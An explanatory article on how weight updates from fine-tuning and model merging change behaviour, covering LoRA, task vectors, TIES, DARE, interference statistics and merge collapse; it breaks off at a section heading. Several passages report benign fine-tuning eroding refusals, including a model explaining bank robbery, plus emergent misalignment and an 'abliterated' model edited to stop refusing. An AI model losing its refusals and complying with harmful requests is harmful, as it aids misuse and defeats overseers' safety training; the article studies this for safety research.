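# How changes in a model's weights explain unexpected behaviour after fine-tuning or merging

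## What are the possible causes when a fine-tuned or merged model behaves unexpectedly?

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed series of multiplications and additions that uses them to turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training changes only the weights. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to some purpose. Merging combines the weights of several models arithmetically, without training. Either can also have unintended effects on behaviour, and since only the weights have changed, the explanation must lie in them.

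Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for 200 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. The model complied with 0.7% of their harmful test requests before training and 34% to 59% afterwards, depending on the random seed. For example, it had declined to explain how to rob a bank, but after training it gave an answer that began with researching the bank's security. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compliance was 0.3%. Both datasets are harmless, so the question is what training on Alpaca did to the weights that training on GSM8K did not.

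### Weights, training stages and adapters

A model's weights are first set in pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to refuse. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This stage can include instruction tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of answers with the better one marked, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Developers combine these methods differently. Citing the developers' own reports, Cao and colleagues list supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation for Llama 3.1, and distillation (training on another model's outputs) followed by reinforcement learning for Gemma 3. Mistral has not described the post-training of Ministral-8B. "The safety training came undone" can therefore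 mean different things for different models.

Fine-tuning by a customer or researcher comes last and usually starts from the finished assistant. Like the earlier training, it adjusts the weights slightly at each step to make the training answers more probable. No part of the network is reserved for what the model learned in post-training.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. The common cheaper method is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to avoid storing a complete copy of the model for each task. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product acts as the change:

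W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 131,072. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. The user can keep the finished adapter in a separate file, or add BA to W₀ and subtract it later.

The saving comes with limits on how the weights can change. A rank-16 adapter can alter a matrix along at most 16 independent directions, and matrices without an adapter do not change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, in one reinforcement-learning comparison, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did and left the embedding and output layers, where tokens enter and leave the network, unchanged.

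### Measuring an update

The natural object of study is the difference between the weights after and before:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_start

Here θ is all the weights written as one long vector, and τ is the update, or task vector. The term "task vector" comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), which subtracts the pre-trained weights from the fine-tuned ones. In the Llama case, the weights to subtract are the assistant's, because fine-tuning started from them.

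Suppose a model has only two weights, starting at (1.0, 2.0), and fine-tune A moves them to (1.3, 2.4). The update is the difference, (0.3, 0.4). The usual measure of how far fine-tuning moved the weights is the update's norm, or length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here the norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

Direction needs a second update for comparison. Let fine-tune B, from the same start, end at (1.4, 1.7), so that its update is (0.4, −0.3), also of norm 0.5. The cosine between two updates is

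cos(τ_A, τ_B) = (τ_A · τ_B) / (‖τ_A‖ ‖τ_B‖)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and summing. Here that gives 0.12 − 0.12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the updates are perpendicular. An update of (0.6, 0.8) would have cosine 1 with A, since it goes the same way twice as far. An update of (−0.3, −0.4) would have cosine −1 and would undo A exactly.

Updates to real models have billions of entries, nearly all tiny. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that supervised fine-tuning usually changes each weight by no more than 0.002. In so many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between two unrelated updates should be near zero, and even a modest positive or negative value is worth explaining.

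Neither number measures how an update is laid out inside the matrices, so two updates of equal norm can change the weights in quite different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. According to *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), one difference is that LoRA can add new dominant directions to a matrix, nearly perpendicular to all of those it had after pre-training, whereas full fine-tuning spreads out its change.

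### How merges combine updates

The oldest merging method is linear averaging, which takes the mean of each weight across the models. In *Model Merging*, Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone trace it to Ruppert in 1988 and to Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, who averaged the weights from successive steps of a single training run. In 1996, Utans used weight averaging to imitate an ensemble of networks while running only one. The "model soups" of 2022 averaged separate fine-tunes of one pre-trained model. Averaging A and B from the example gives (1.35, 2.05).

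Task arithmetic, from Ilharco and colleagues, adds the updates to the starting weights after multiplying them by a merge coefficient λ:

θ_merged = θ_start + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

With λ = ½, this is the plain average again. The advantage is that we can choose λ freely, and a negative λ subtracts a behaviour instead of adding it.

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, came to merging from computer graphics. It joins two weight vectors along an arc instead of a straight line, because the midpoint of a straight line between two vectors of equal length is shorter than either. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the formula, in which Ω is the angle between the vectors and α runs from 0 to 1:

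[sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_A + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ_B

When Ω is very small, as it will be for two light fine-tunes of the same model, the arc is almost a straight line and SLERP is almost an average.

Updates can cancel when they are averaged. In the example, A raises the second weight by 0.4 and B lowers it by 0.3, so averaging leaves a change of only 0.05 and neither fine-tune keeps the change it needed. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) proposed three steps to address this: trim each update to its largest entries (the top 20% in the default recipe), choose the sign with the greater total movement for each weight, and average only the entries with that sign. Without the trimming, which makes little sense for two weights, A and B merge into an update of (0.35, 0.4). This keeps A's full change to the second weight and discards B's.

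DARE, a method from Yu and colleagues, randomly drops each entry of an update with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). It is often applied before another merging method. At p = 0.9, about one entry in ten remains, scaled up tenfold, and the expected output of each linear layer for a given input stays the same. However, the update's norm grows by a factor of about √10, roughly 3.2, and its cosine with the original update falls to about 0.32. Yu and colleagues report that models often keep their skills at this drop rate, which is a reason not to infer behaviour directly from a norm or a cosine.

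All of these methods want models with a shared starting point. The hidden units of a network can trade places without any change in what the network computes, so two networks trained from separate random starts may hold the same feature in different positions, and averaging them mixes unrelated things. Fine-tunes of one model keep their units lined up. They also stay close together, which matters because of a standard bound that Song and Zheng quote. For two trained models the loss (the average error on some data) of the midpoint exceeds the mean of the two losses by at most

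(L/8) ‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

where L is a constant that limits how sharply the loss can curve. The bound concerns average error. A merged model can score well on average and still lose a behaviour, such as refusing, that comes up in few of the test prompts.

### Five candidate causes

It helps to write the Alpaca-trained model as a sum:

θ_tuned = θ_base + τ_post + τ_new

An assistant fine-tuned on Alpaca has two weight updates, one from post-training and one from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning an assistant therefore looks much like a merge, except that the second update was trained with the first already in place.

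One possible cause is interference, where adding τ_new disrupts part of the effect of τ_post. Yadav and colleagues identify two ways this happens in a merge. Updates can have opposite signs on the same weight, or entries that matter little to one model can dilute an important entry of another. Song and Zheng add unequal magnitudes, where the larger update overwhelms the smaller. The skills of two merged specialist models can damage each other in this way, and a refusal habit and a new habit of answering everything could conceivably do the same.

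Reversion means that the model's behaviour returns to that of the base model. If post-training added a thin layer of refusal to a base model that had none, anything that weakens the layer should bring back the older behaviour. Reversion is harder to check than it sounds, because the model could start giving base-like answers without its weights moving back towards θ_base.

The damage may come mainly from the size of the update. Refusal might be fragile enough that any sufficiently large change to the weights would disrupt it, whatever the direction. If so, Alpaca and GSM8K affect refusal differently because training on one moved the weights further.

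The cause may instead be the direction of the weight change, with a small change in a harmful direction doing more damage than a large change in another. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, 2023) gives this some theoretical support. It attributes the success of task arithmetic to weight disentanglement, in which distinct directions in weight space govern separate parts of a model's behaviour. If refusal has its own directions, an update that avoids them should leave refusal unchanged at almost any reasonable size.

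The last and most ordinary possible cause is that the model learned something from the data. Alpaca contains no instruction to help bank robbers, but its examples repeatedly show a request followed directly by a helpful answer, and a model could learn from them to always answer. The same question arises more sharply with emergent misalignment, where training on narrowly harmful data such as insecure code leads to bad behaviour on unrelated prompts. New learning and reversion are both plausible explanations for it.

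These five causes can occur together. Every update has a size and a direction, and the data largely determine the direction. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, a task vector approximates a gradient, the list of nudges that the training data give to the starting weights. Suppose that fine-tuning on Alpaca teaches the model to answer everything, that the resulting update points partly against the post-training update, and that a larger step in that direction cancels more of the post-training update. The model would then drift back to answering as its base model did, and all five causes would describe that change.

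The possible causes lead to different predictions. A random update of the same norm should do comparable harm if the update's size is what matters, but not if its direction is. If the content of the fine-tuning data is essential, the model should still refuse after a control fine-tune that uses the same procedure with different data. If the model has reverted to the base model's behaviour, its changed answers should resemble the base model's specifically. If another update is interfering with the lost behaviour, that behaviour should return once the competing update is removed.

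### Why before and after are not enough

A comparison of refusal rates before and after fine-tuning tests none of these predictions. The two models differ in the data they have seen, in the length and direction of the update, and possibly in their closeness to the base model, all at the same time. The refusal rate is also a blunt instrument. As Cao and colleagues point out, it gives the same reading for a model that no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and for a model that distinguishes them perfectly well and answers anyway. (Their own fine-tunes were of the latter sort.)

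Comparing Alpaca with GSM8K shows that 200 LoRA steps at those settings do not, by themselves, remove this Llama model's refusals. It does not show whether Alpaca's content or the size of the weight update caused the higher compliance after training on Alpaca, since the same number of steps can move the weights different distances. The comparison with full fine-tuning is even harder to interpret. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca raised compliance further, to between 74% and 83%, but Cao and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower and trained every weight instead of adapters on the attention layers alone. Any of these changes could explain the difference.

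The result also differs between starting models. The GSM8K recipe left Llama's refusals intact, but it raised the compliance of OLMo-2-13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from 1% to between 24% and 36%.

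## How do weight updates interfere when models are merged?

Merging adds or averages weights in the hope of combining what the models can do, but a network's output is not a sum over its weights. For example, a toy network with two weights in a row, f(x) = w₁ · w₂ · x, outputs x when both weights are 1. One fine-tune raises w₁ by 1, and another raises w₂ by 1. Each update on its own adds x to the output, making it 2x. A merge with both updates outputs 2 · 2 · x = 4x, rather than the 3x it would output if the effects added.

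With changes of a and b, the merged output is

(1 + a)(1 + b)x = (1 + a + b + ab)x

Here a and b are the separate effects of the two fine-tunes. The product ab appears only when both updates are present, so no test of either fine-tune alone could reveal it. It hardly matters when the updates are small. At a = b = 0.002, the usual upper limit that Yu and colleagues reported for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, ab is 0.000004, a five-hundredth of either separate effect. At a = b = 1, it is as large as each of them. A language model has dozens of layers in sequence, so its output contains a vast number of these products, and large updates can combine to produce behaviour that neither fine-tune would lead anyone to expect.

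Researchers use "interference" for two different quantities. One is the part of the updates that disappears when they are averaged, which can be computed from the weights without running the merged model. The other is the difference between the merged model's outputs and the outputs predicted from the separate fine-tunes.

### What averaging removes

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, work from the weights. Take a single weight, and let τ₁ to τ_K be the changes that K fine-tunes make to it, with mean m. Define the total power P as the average of the squared changes. After averaging, only the squared mean m² remains. The interference I is the difference:

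I = P − m²

Expanding a square shows what this quantity is. The average of (τ_k − m)² equals P − 2m · m + m², which is P − m². The interference at a weight is therefore exactly the variance of the changes across the fine-tunes, and

total power = squared mean + interference

This is arithmetic and holds for any numbers. (Krogh and Vedelsby used the same identity in 1994 to describe disagreement within an ensemble of networks.)

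Suppose one fine-tune changes a weight by +0.04 and another changes it by −0.02. The squares of these changes are 0.0016 and 0.0004, and the total power is their average, 0.0010. Merging by averaging gives a change of +0.01, whose square is 0.0001. The interference is the difference, 0.0009, so averaging removes nine tenths of the power.

Suppose instead that the second fine-tune leaves the weight unchanged, so the changes are +0.04 and 0. The total power is 0.0008, the mean is 0.02 and the squared mean is 0.0004, which leaves an interference of 0.0004. Half the power is lost even though the two fine-tunes didn't change the weight in opposite directions, because averaging shrinks a change that only one model made.

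Lee and colleagues separate cancellation from one-sided change because the two call for different treatment. Cancellation occurs when fine-tunes push a weight in opposite directions. A one-sided change occurs when one fine-tune moves a weight and the others barely change it, and it may hold knowledge that only one specialist has. For two models, the cancelled power at a weight is the square of the smaller change, by magnitude, when the two changes have opposite signs. Changes of +0.04 and −0.02 give 0.02² = 0.0004, or 44% of the interference at that weight, while changes of +0.04 and 0 give zero. The cancellation ratio ρ is the total cancelled power across all merged weights divided by the merge's total interference.

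### Which merges collapse

To turn interference into a forecast, Lee and colleagues assume that each update consists of a signal common to all the fine-tunes plus independent noise. Averaging K updates divides the variance of the noise by K, and multiplying the average by a merge coefficient c multiplies the noise by c. With the measured interference standing in for the unknown noise variance, the disturbance that a merge adds to the base model is

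interference score = c · √(I / K)

where I is now the average over the merged weights. The coefficient here acts on the average, not on the sum. The default is 1/K, so a merge of two models adds a quarter of each update. Before averaging, the method also rescales every update to the norm of the shortest one.

They computed the score for 22 merges of two to eight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek families, and tested each merged model on six standard benchmarks. Fifteen merges scored within a point of the base model or above it. The other seven collapsed, either falling more than ten points below the base model or losing the ability to predict ordinary text. A threshold of 0.0019 on the score flagged five of these seven and none of the other fifteen.

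Lee and colleagues set the threshold using nine merges, then made fourteen predictions before evaluating the models. Twelve were correct, including all three predictions of collapse. The two errors were models that collapsed despite scores in the safe range.

One of the correct forecasts concerned two models built for the purpose from Qwen2.5-1.5B. One continued pre-training on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them did little harm, and the merged model scored 55.4 against the base model's 56.1. Another billion tokens at five times the learning rate made each model better in its own field but pushed the pair over the threshold, and the merged model's score fell to 35.8.

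Typical supervised fine-tuning changes weights too little for a merge to reach the threshold. If no weight changes by more than 0.002, the interference cannot exceed 0.002², and a merge of two such models at the default coefficient cannot score above about 0.0007. Five of the seven collapses involved Qwen's Coder model, which comes from continued pre-training on code, and all seven happened on Qwen2.5 models. Nobody yet knows how well the threshold would detect a collapse in another model family.

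The score missed two collapses. One merge combined Qwen2.5-7B's Coder with Coder-Instruct, the assistant version of the same model, and fell from 68.1 to 39.3. The other combined the Math model with a finance model and fell to 37.0. In both pairs the updates were large but mostly agreed, so their variance was small and the score was low. The Coder merge is in effect the base model moved about halfway towards Coder, yet it performs far worse than either of those models. The two specialists disagreed too little for disagreement to be the main cause. Part of the damage may come from a mismatch between layers, since Lee and colleagues merged only the feed-forward layers and kept the base model's attention layers.

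Lee and colleagues' comparison of rival statistics also favours the size of the updates over variance, which they present as the key. They rated each statistic by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen collapse scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless merge, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The interference score reached 0.98. Replacing the interference in the formula with either the total power or the squared mean gave a perfect 1.00. Both replacements measure how large the updates are, regardless of whether they conflict.

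Sign conflict predicted merge collapse worse than chance. The cancellation ratio had an AUC of 0.25, so merges with more opposing signs were usually safer, and a broader measure of disagreement had an AUC of 0.08. A likely reason is that light fine-tunes on unrelated data move weights in nearly unrelated directions. Their signs then disagree about half the time, but the changes are too small for this to do harm. The updates of Math and Coder, a pair that collapses when merged, disagree in sign on 42% of weights, which is less than chance. When Lee and colleagues merged between two and eight light fine-tunes made with the same recipe, the cancellation ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed within a point of the base model.

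Adding Qwen's Instruct model to the merge of Math and Coder raised the merge's score from 49.5 to 68.6, even though the cancellation ratio rose from 0.29 to 0.44. The interference score fell a hundredfold. The third model presumably helped because its update was much shorter, and the method shrinks all the other updates to match the shortest.

This casts some doubt on the central step of TIES-Merging, which is to settle sign conflicts. TIES did improve the collapsed merge of Math and Coder from 49.5 to 61.1, but it also shortened the merged update by a fifth, and the unmerged base model scored 68.0.

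### Does the repair save the merge?

Lee and colleagues also offer a repair called PRISM. It averages the updates first and then applies a soft threshold to the average: entries smaller than the threshold become zero, and the rest move towards zero by the threshold amount. With a threshold of 0.03, an entry of 0.05 becomes 0.02 and an entry of 0.01 vanishes. Each layer gets its own threshold,

threshold = √I · √(2 log n)

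where I is the layer's average interference and n is the number of merged weights in it. The formula comes from signal processing, where it removes noise from a measured signal. If less than a tenth of the interference comes from cancellation, PRISM leaves the average alone, to avoid deleting one-sided changes that may be useful.

The most closely studied merge combined Qwen2.5-7B's Math and Coder models. The tests were GSM8K and MATH-500, which consist of mathematics problems, and HumanEval and MBPP, which consist of programming problems. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

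| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 | 63.8 |
| Math specialist | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 | 56.2 |
| Coder specialist | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
| Merge by plain averaging | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 27.4 |
| Merge after PRISM | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 62.8 |

The repaired merge improves greatly on plain averaging but still scores lower than the base model on all four tests. Merging a mathematics model with a coding model is meant to combine their skills, but on MATH-500 the repaired merge scores 23 points below the mathematics model and 8 below the base model.

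This happens because the repaired update has only 2.2% of the norm of the plain average, which leaves the model very close to the base model. An entry survives only if it exceeds √(2 log n) times the typical disagreement in its layer. A layer has around 100 million merged weights, so this factor is about 6, and the formula alone would keep 0.01% of entries. To prevent this, a safety rule keeps the largest 0.1% of each matrix. This rule decided the outcome in every layer, and doubling or tripling the threshold produced exactly the same model. The measured interference therefore did not affect which entries survived here.

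Lee and colleagues tested this objection with a norm-matched control. They scaled down the plain average by a constant so that its norm matched that of PRISM's update. The control also avoided the collapse, scoring 68.1 on the six benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for PRISM and 68.0 for the base model. Shrinking the update is therefore enough to prevent the collapse, and the method of shrinking matters little.

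PRISM has one result that shrinking alone does not reproduce. In a different coding evaluation, with other prompts and stricter tests, it beat both the control and the base model on all four measures. On HumanEval it scored 65.9, against 62.2 for the control and 62.8 for the base model. The lead over the base model is about five problems out of 164, so it is only suggestive. If the lead is real, it would mean that the few largest entries carry some coding skill that shrinking all entries equally weakens.

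The effect of size is even clearer when only the merge coefficient changes. The plain average of Math and Coder scored 63.4 at c = 0.3, 49.5 at 0.5, 35.1 at 0.7 and 28.8 at 1. All four merges have the same updates, signs and proportion of conflict, and differ only in the length of the step.

Shrinking also hurts performance when the merge has no problem to repair. Two Llama-3.1-8B fine-tunes merged by plain averaging scored 62.6, above the base model's 59.3, but PRISM would have lowered the merged model's score to 59.6. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend the repair only above the threshold.

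### Comparing a merge with the sum of its parts

All these quantities describe weights. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, instead measured interference in the outputs of real models. For a given prompt, they ran the base model, the model with update A, the model with update B and the model with both. They predicted the merged model's output by adding the separate effects of A and B to the base model's output, then compared the prediction with what the merged model actually produced.

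The prediction uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

logits(predicted) = logits(A) + logits(B) − logits(base)

For each token, the logit rule multiplies the probabilities under A and B, divides by the probability under the base model, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no", the base model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, and each fine-tune raises it to 80%. The rule gives 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28 for "yes" and 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.08 for "no", so it predicts a probability of 1.28 / 1.36, or 94%, for "yes". Adding the two gains directly would give 110%, which is impossible. The updates interact on this prompt if the merged model's probability of "yes" differs from 94%, for example if it is 70%.

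To measure the gap, Zhu and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two sets of probabilities that is zero when they are identical. Their interaction ratio is

R = (distance from the merged model to the prediction) / (distance from the merged model to the base model)

Both distances are averages over 60 prompts and 36 combinations of merge coefficients between 0.2 and 1.2. A ratio of 8% means that the departure from simple addition is 8% as large as the total change the merge made. The prediction uses the actual outputs of A and B at each coefficient, so the departure excludes nonlinear effects of either update alone and reflects only their joint effect.

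An update with a small norm could seem to interfere little merely because it hardly changes the model, just as ab is negligible when a and b are small. Zhu and colleagues therefore rescaled every update to the same norm before merging (norm matching), so that differences in R must come from direction.

They trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B for mathematics, code, general instructions and safety, with three random seeds each, and compared two merges that shared the same code adapter. On code prompts, R was 8.5% for code with safety and 2.5% for code with mathematics, a contrast of 6.0 percentage points. The contrast was 7.6 points on general instructions and 0.1 points on mathematics prompts. Whether two updates interfere therefore depends on the kind of input used to test the merged models.

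The same contrast appeared on code and instruction prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a half-billion-parameter model trained with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, so it is not specific to one small model. Before training adapters for summarisation and translation, Zhu and colleagues also predicted which pairs would interact more, and all eight comparisons matched their predictions. This result is not decisive, because the design was so small that a perfect score had a one-in-twelve chance of arising at random.

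Two further tests provide reference points for the ratio. When the code adapter was merged with a random direction of the same norm, the two hardly interacted, with R between 0.1% and 0.5%. Zhu and colleagues had expected two code adapters trained on the same data with different seeds to combine cleanly, but their R on code prompts was 9.3%, higher than the 8.5% for code with safety.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Knowledge Hurts*, describe a mechanism that would produce this. When several updates push a matrix's output in the same direction, adding them counts the shared part once for each model. They compare how strongly the merged update acts along task i's own direction with how strongly task i's update did alone. For a plain sum, this factor is

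s = 1 + (sum of the other tasks' overlaps with task i) / (squared length of task i's own part)

If the other tasks' updates are perpendicular to task i's, s is 1 and task i keeps what it learned. If one other task's update has an identical part, s is 2 and the merge overshoots by a factor of two. The merged model then does something that no fine-tune trained it to do, even though the updates don't conflict.

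Averaging eight updates would correct the size of a part common to all of them but shrink a part that only one model has to an eighth, so no single merge coefficient suits both. Li and colleagues, working mainly with a merge of eight image classifiers, found the excess concentrated in the few strongest directions of the merged matrices. Scaling down those directions without changing where they point improved plain task arithmetic by 13%.

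The high ratio for two adapters of the same task fits this account, since merging them nearly doubles the step along a shared direction. The ratio does not prove the account, however, because a longer step is also more affected by any curvature in that direction, and Zhu and colleagues caution that their test mixes the two effects.

### Why the prompt format changes the answer

Zhu and colleagues found that the contrast between the two merges depended on the text around the prompt. Their adapters were trained on examples in the Alpaca template, which puts a fixed introduction and headings around each instruction. On 60 public coding prompts, the contrast was 6.9 points without any template and 0.3 points with the Alpaca template.

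This effect depends on whether the adapters were trained on the chat template. The adapters had not been trained on ChatML, the native chat format of Qwen models, and the contrast there was 12.5 points. The researchers had wrongly predicted that any chat format would have the effect.

Zhu (2026), in the companion paper *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, traced the fall in the ratio to its denominator, the average distance between the merged model and the base model. With the training template in place, prompts have the format both adapters were trained on, and both change the output strongly. The distance therefore rose about thirteenfold, from 0.025 to 0.32. The interaction did not shrink, and in some cases it grew. An interaction of 0.002, for instance, is 8% of 0.025 but 0.6% of 0.32. Two other instruction templates had the same effect, while a prefix of equal length with no instruction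 did not.

The template also does not reliably make interactions look small. When six updates were merged instead of two, the denominator stayed within 1% of its earlier value, but the interaction grew 111-fold, and in that case the template raised the ratio. Most people test a merged model only in its training format, so they may miss a difference that appears when a user types a bare prompt.

To test whether a large interaction is what breaks a merge, Zhu removed the interaction. At a chosen layer, the interaction is the merged model's internal state minus the states of the two single-update models plus the state of the base model. For example, if the base state is x, each single-update state is 2x and the merged state is 4x, then the interaction is x. Subtracting the interaction while the model runs returns the layer's state to the additive prediction.

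Subtracting the interaction between the updates, which forces the model to behave additively, repaired almost nothing in merges that had collapsed. In a small model, the failed coding score did not change. In Qwen2.5-7B, the recovery was at most 4%, even when Zhu removed the interaction at every position in the text. The collapse must therefore come from the separate effects of the updates at the strength used in the merge.

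That conclusion agrees with the merge of Coder and Coder-Instruct, which collapsed without disagreement, and with the way accuracy fell as the merge coefficient rose. The evidence for it comes only from LoRA adapters of a single rank, and at 7B only one of three seeds met Zhu's own definition of a collapse. Still, neither of two quite different methods, one based on weights and the other on internal states, traced collapse to conflict between the models.

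Zhu recommends ranking merging methods on badly damaged models by how far the merged model's internal states have drifted from those of the specialists. This measure ranked the methods correctly at both model sizes, but the interaction ratio did not.

### What makes a model easy to merge

Some fine-tuned models lose more accuracy in a merge than others, partly because they were trained for longer. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained specialist models for between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged those trained for the same number of steps. In one test, they fine-tuned T5-Base, an older language model with 220 million parameters, separately on seven language tasks. As training increased from 256 to 2,048 steps, the specialists' own accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the merged model's accuracy fell by 3.7 points with task arithmetic and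 4.5 with TIES. With LoRA adapters, the drop under TIES was 9.9 points. Image classifiers showed the same pattern.

Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to memorisation. In the image tasks, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the remaining error after the first 100 steps, so late training consisted largely of learning unusual examples one by one. They estimated how much a model's confidence on a hard example depended on having trained on that example. This estimate rose from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048. Merging then destroyed much of this late learning. Over half of the training examples that a specialist got right and the merged model got wrong came from the hardest 30%.

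The evidence that memorisation causes the poor merges is weaker. Sign conflicts and the variance between updates both grew with training time, but variance grows automatically as updates get longer, and sign conflict predicted harm poorly in Lee and colleagues' merges. When Horoi and colleagues removed the hardest examples from the training data, merging got worse. Plain averaging, which gives each of seven updates a weight of one seventh, did no worse after longer full fine-tuning, though it scored lower than the other methods. These results are compatible with the simpler view that long training makes updates too long for the larger coefficients that other methods use.

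Whatever the reason, ending each T5 specialist's training when its validation accuracy levelled off, after 269 steps on average, raised the TIES merge's accuracy from 72.2% to 77.0%. It lowered the specialists' own accuracy by less than a point.

What the model knew beforehand also affects whether an update survives merging. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 1,931 multiple-choice questions about people, places and works. It got 824 wrong. For each of those, they trained a separate adapter on a relevant Wikipedia article, and 639 of the adapters corrected the answer. They then merged each adapter with random sets of 50 others and recorded how often the correction survived.

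Corrections survived merging more often when the base model had assigned its wrong answer only slightly more probability than the correct one. An adapter's survival also depended little on which other adapters it was merged with. Adapters that always survived random merges also survived merges with fragile ones. This looks more like dilution than conflict, with merging weakening every update but leaving enough of it to correct a model that was nearly right.

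Rahamim and colleagues report a similar pattern for 81 task adapters on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Tasks that the starting model already did well kept higher accuracy after merging. This result is less informative because even if a merge erased an adapter completely, accuracy would fall back to the starting model's level, and tasks with a high starting level would still look robust. The factual questions avoid this problem because the base model had failed all of them.

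Rahamim and colleagues found that the norm of an update was a weak predictor of its survival. Among the factual adapters, the correlation between norm and survival was 0.10. Among the task adapters, only the most fragile group stood out, with an average norm of 1.15 against 0.57 to 0.73 for the other groups. This need not contradict the merges of Lee and colleagues, in which size separated every collapse from every harmless case. The total-power score of their mildest collapse was 21 times that of their heaviest harmless merge, whereas Rahamim and colleagues compared light adapters of broadly similar size. These results do not establish whether norm predicts forgetting within a single fine-tune.

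Most people who merge models download fine-tuned models rather than train their own. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, imitated this by collecting twelve public fine-tunes for each of four Llama and Qwen models. They merged random subsets with six methods and tested the results on sixteen benchmarks. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat the model they started from. Merges made with plain task arithmetic beat that model in 49% of cases when they combined two fine-tunes, 88% when they combined four, and every case when they combined six or more. Task arithmetic was the only method that gave reliable and noticeable gains, though these averaged only one percentage point when all twelve fine-tunes were merged.

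The more elaborate methods did worse. TIES gained 0.1 points on average with twelve models. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which rebuild the update from its strongest directions, lost 2.4 and 5.4 points and moved the weights several times further from the starting model than the other methods. After tuning, Hitit and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 for TIES and 1.0 for task arithmetic. This kept TIES close to the starting model, so the comparison between the two is not quite even. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best single fine-tune outscored the average merge at every size.

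A merged model can also gain one point across sixteen benchmarks while its behaviour changes greatly in ways that none of them measures. Both Llama collections included an "abliterated" model, whose makers had edited its weights to stop it refusing requests, and the smaller Llama's collection also included a safety fine-tune. None of the sixteen benchmarks tests refusal, so the scores cannot show which of these opposing changes had more effect on the merged model.

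## Which behaviours survive a merge?

Merging can either damage or restore a model's safety training. Hammoud and colleagues (2024) showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones compromised the safety of the merged model. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) averaged a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which recovered much of the safety lost in fine-tuning and kept the new skill. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) interpolated between a specialist update and an alignment update. The resulting Llama-3 models for medicine and finance were safer and lost little or nothing on tests of their own fields.

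These results are compatible, because a merge tends to keep what its parents share and to weaken what only one of them has. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merges of instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards the base model's level. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, barely moved, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. This fits the pattern, because both parents had the knowledge but only the instruction-tuned one had the safety training. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model. Its measurements are consistent with this, but it isn't guaranteed, since Lee and colleagues' halfway merge of Qwen's base and Coder models performed far worse than either parent.

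### Refusing harm and grading it

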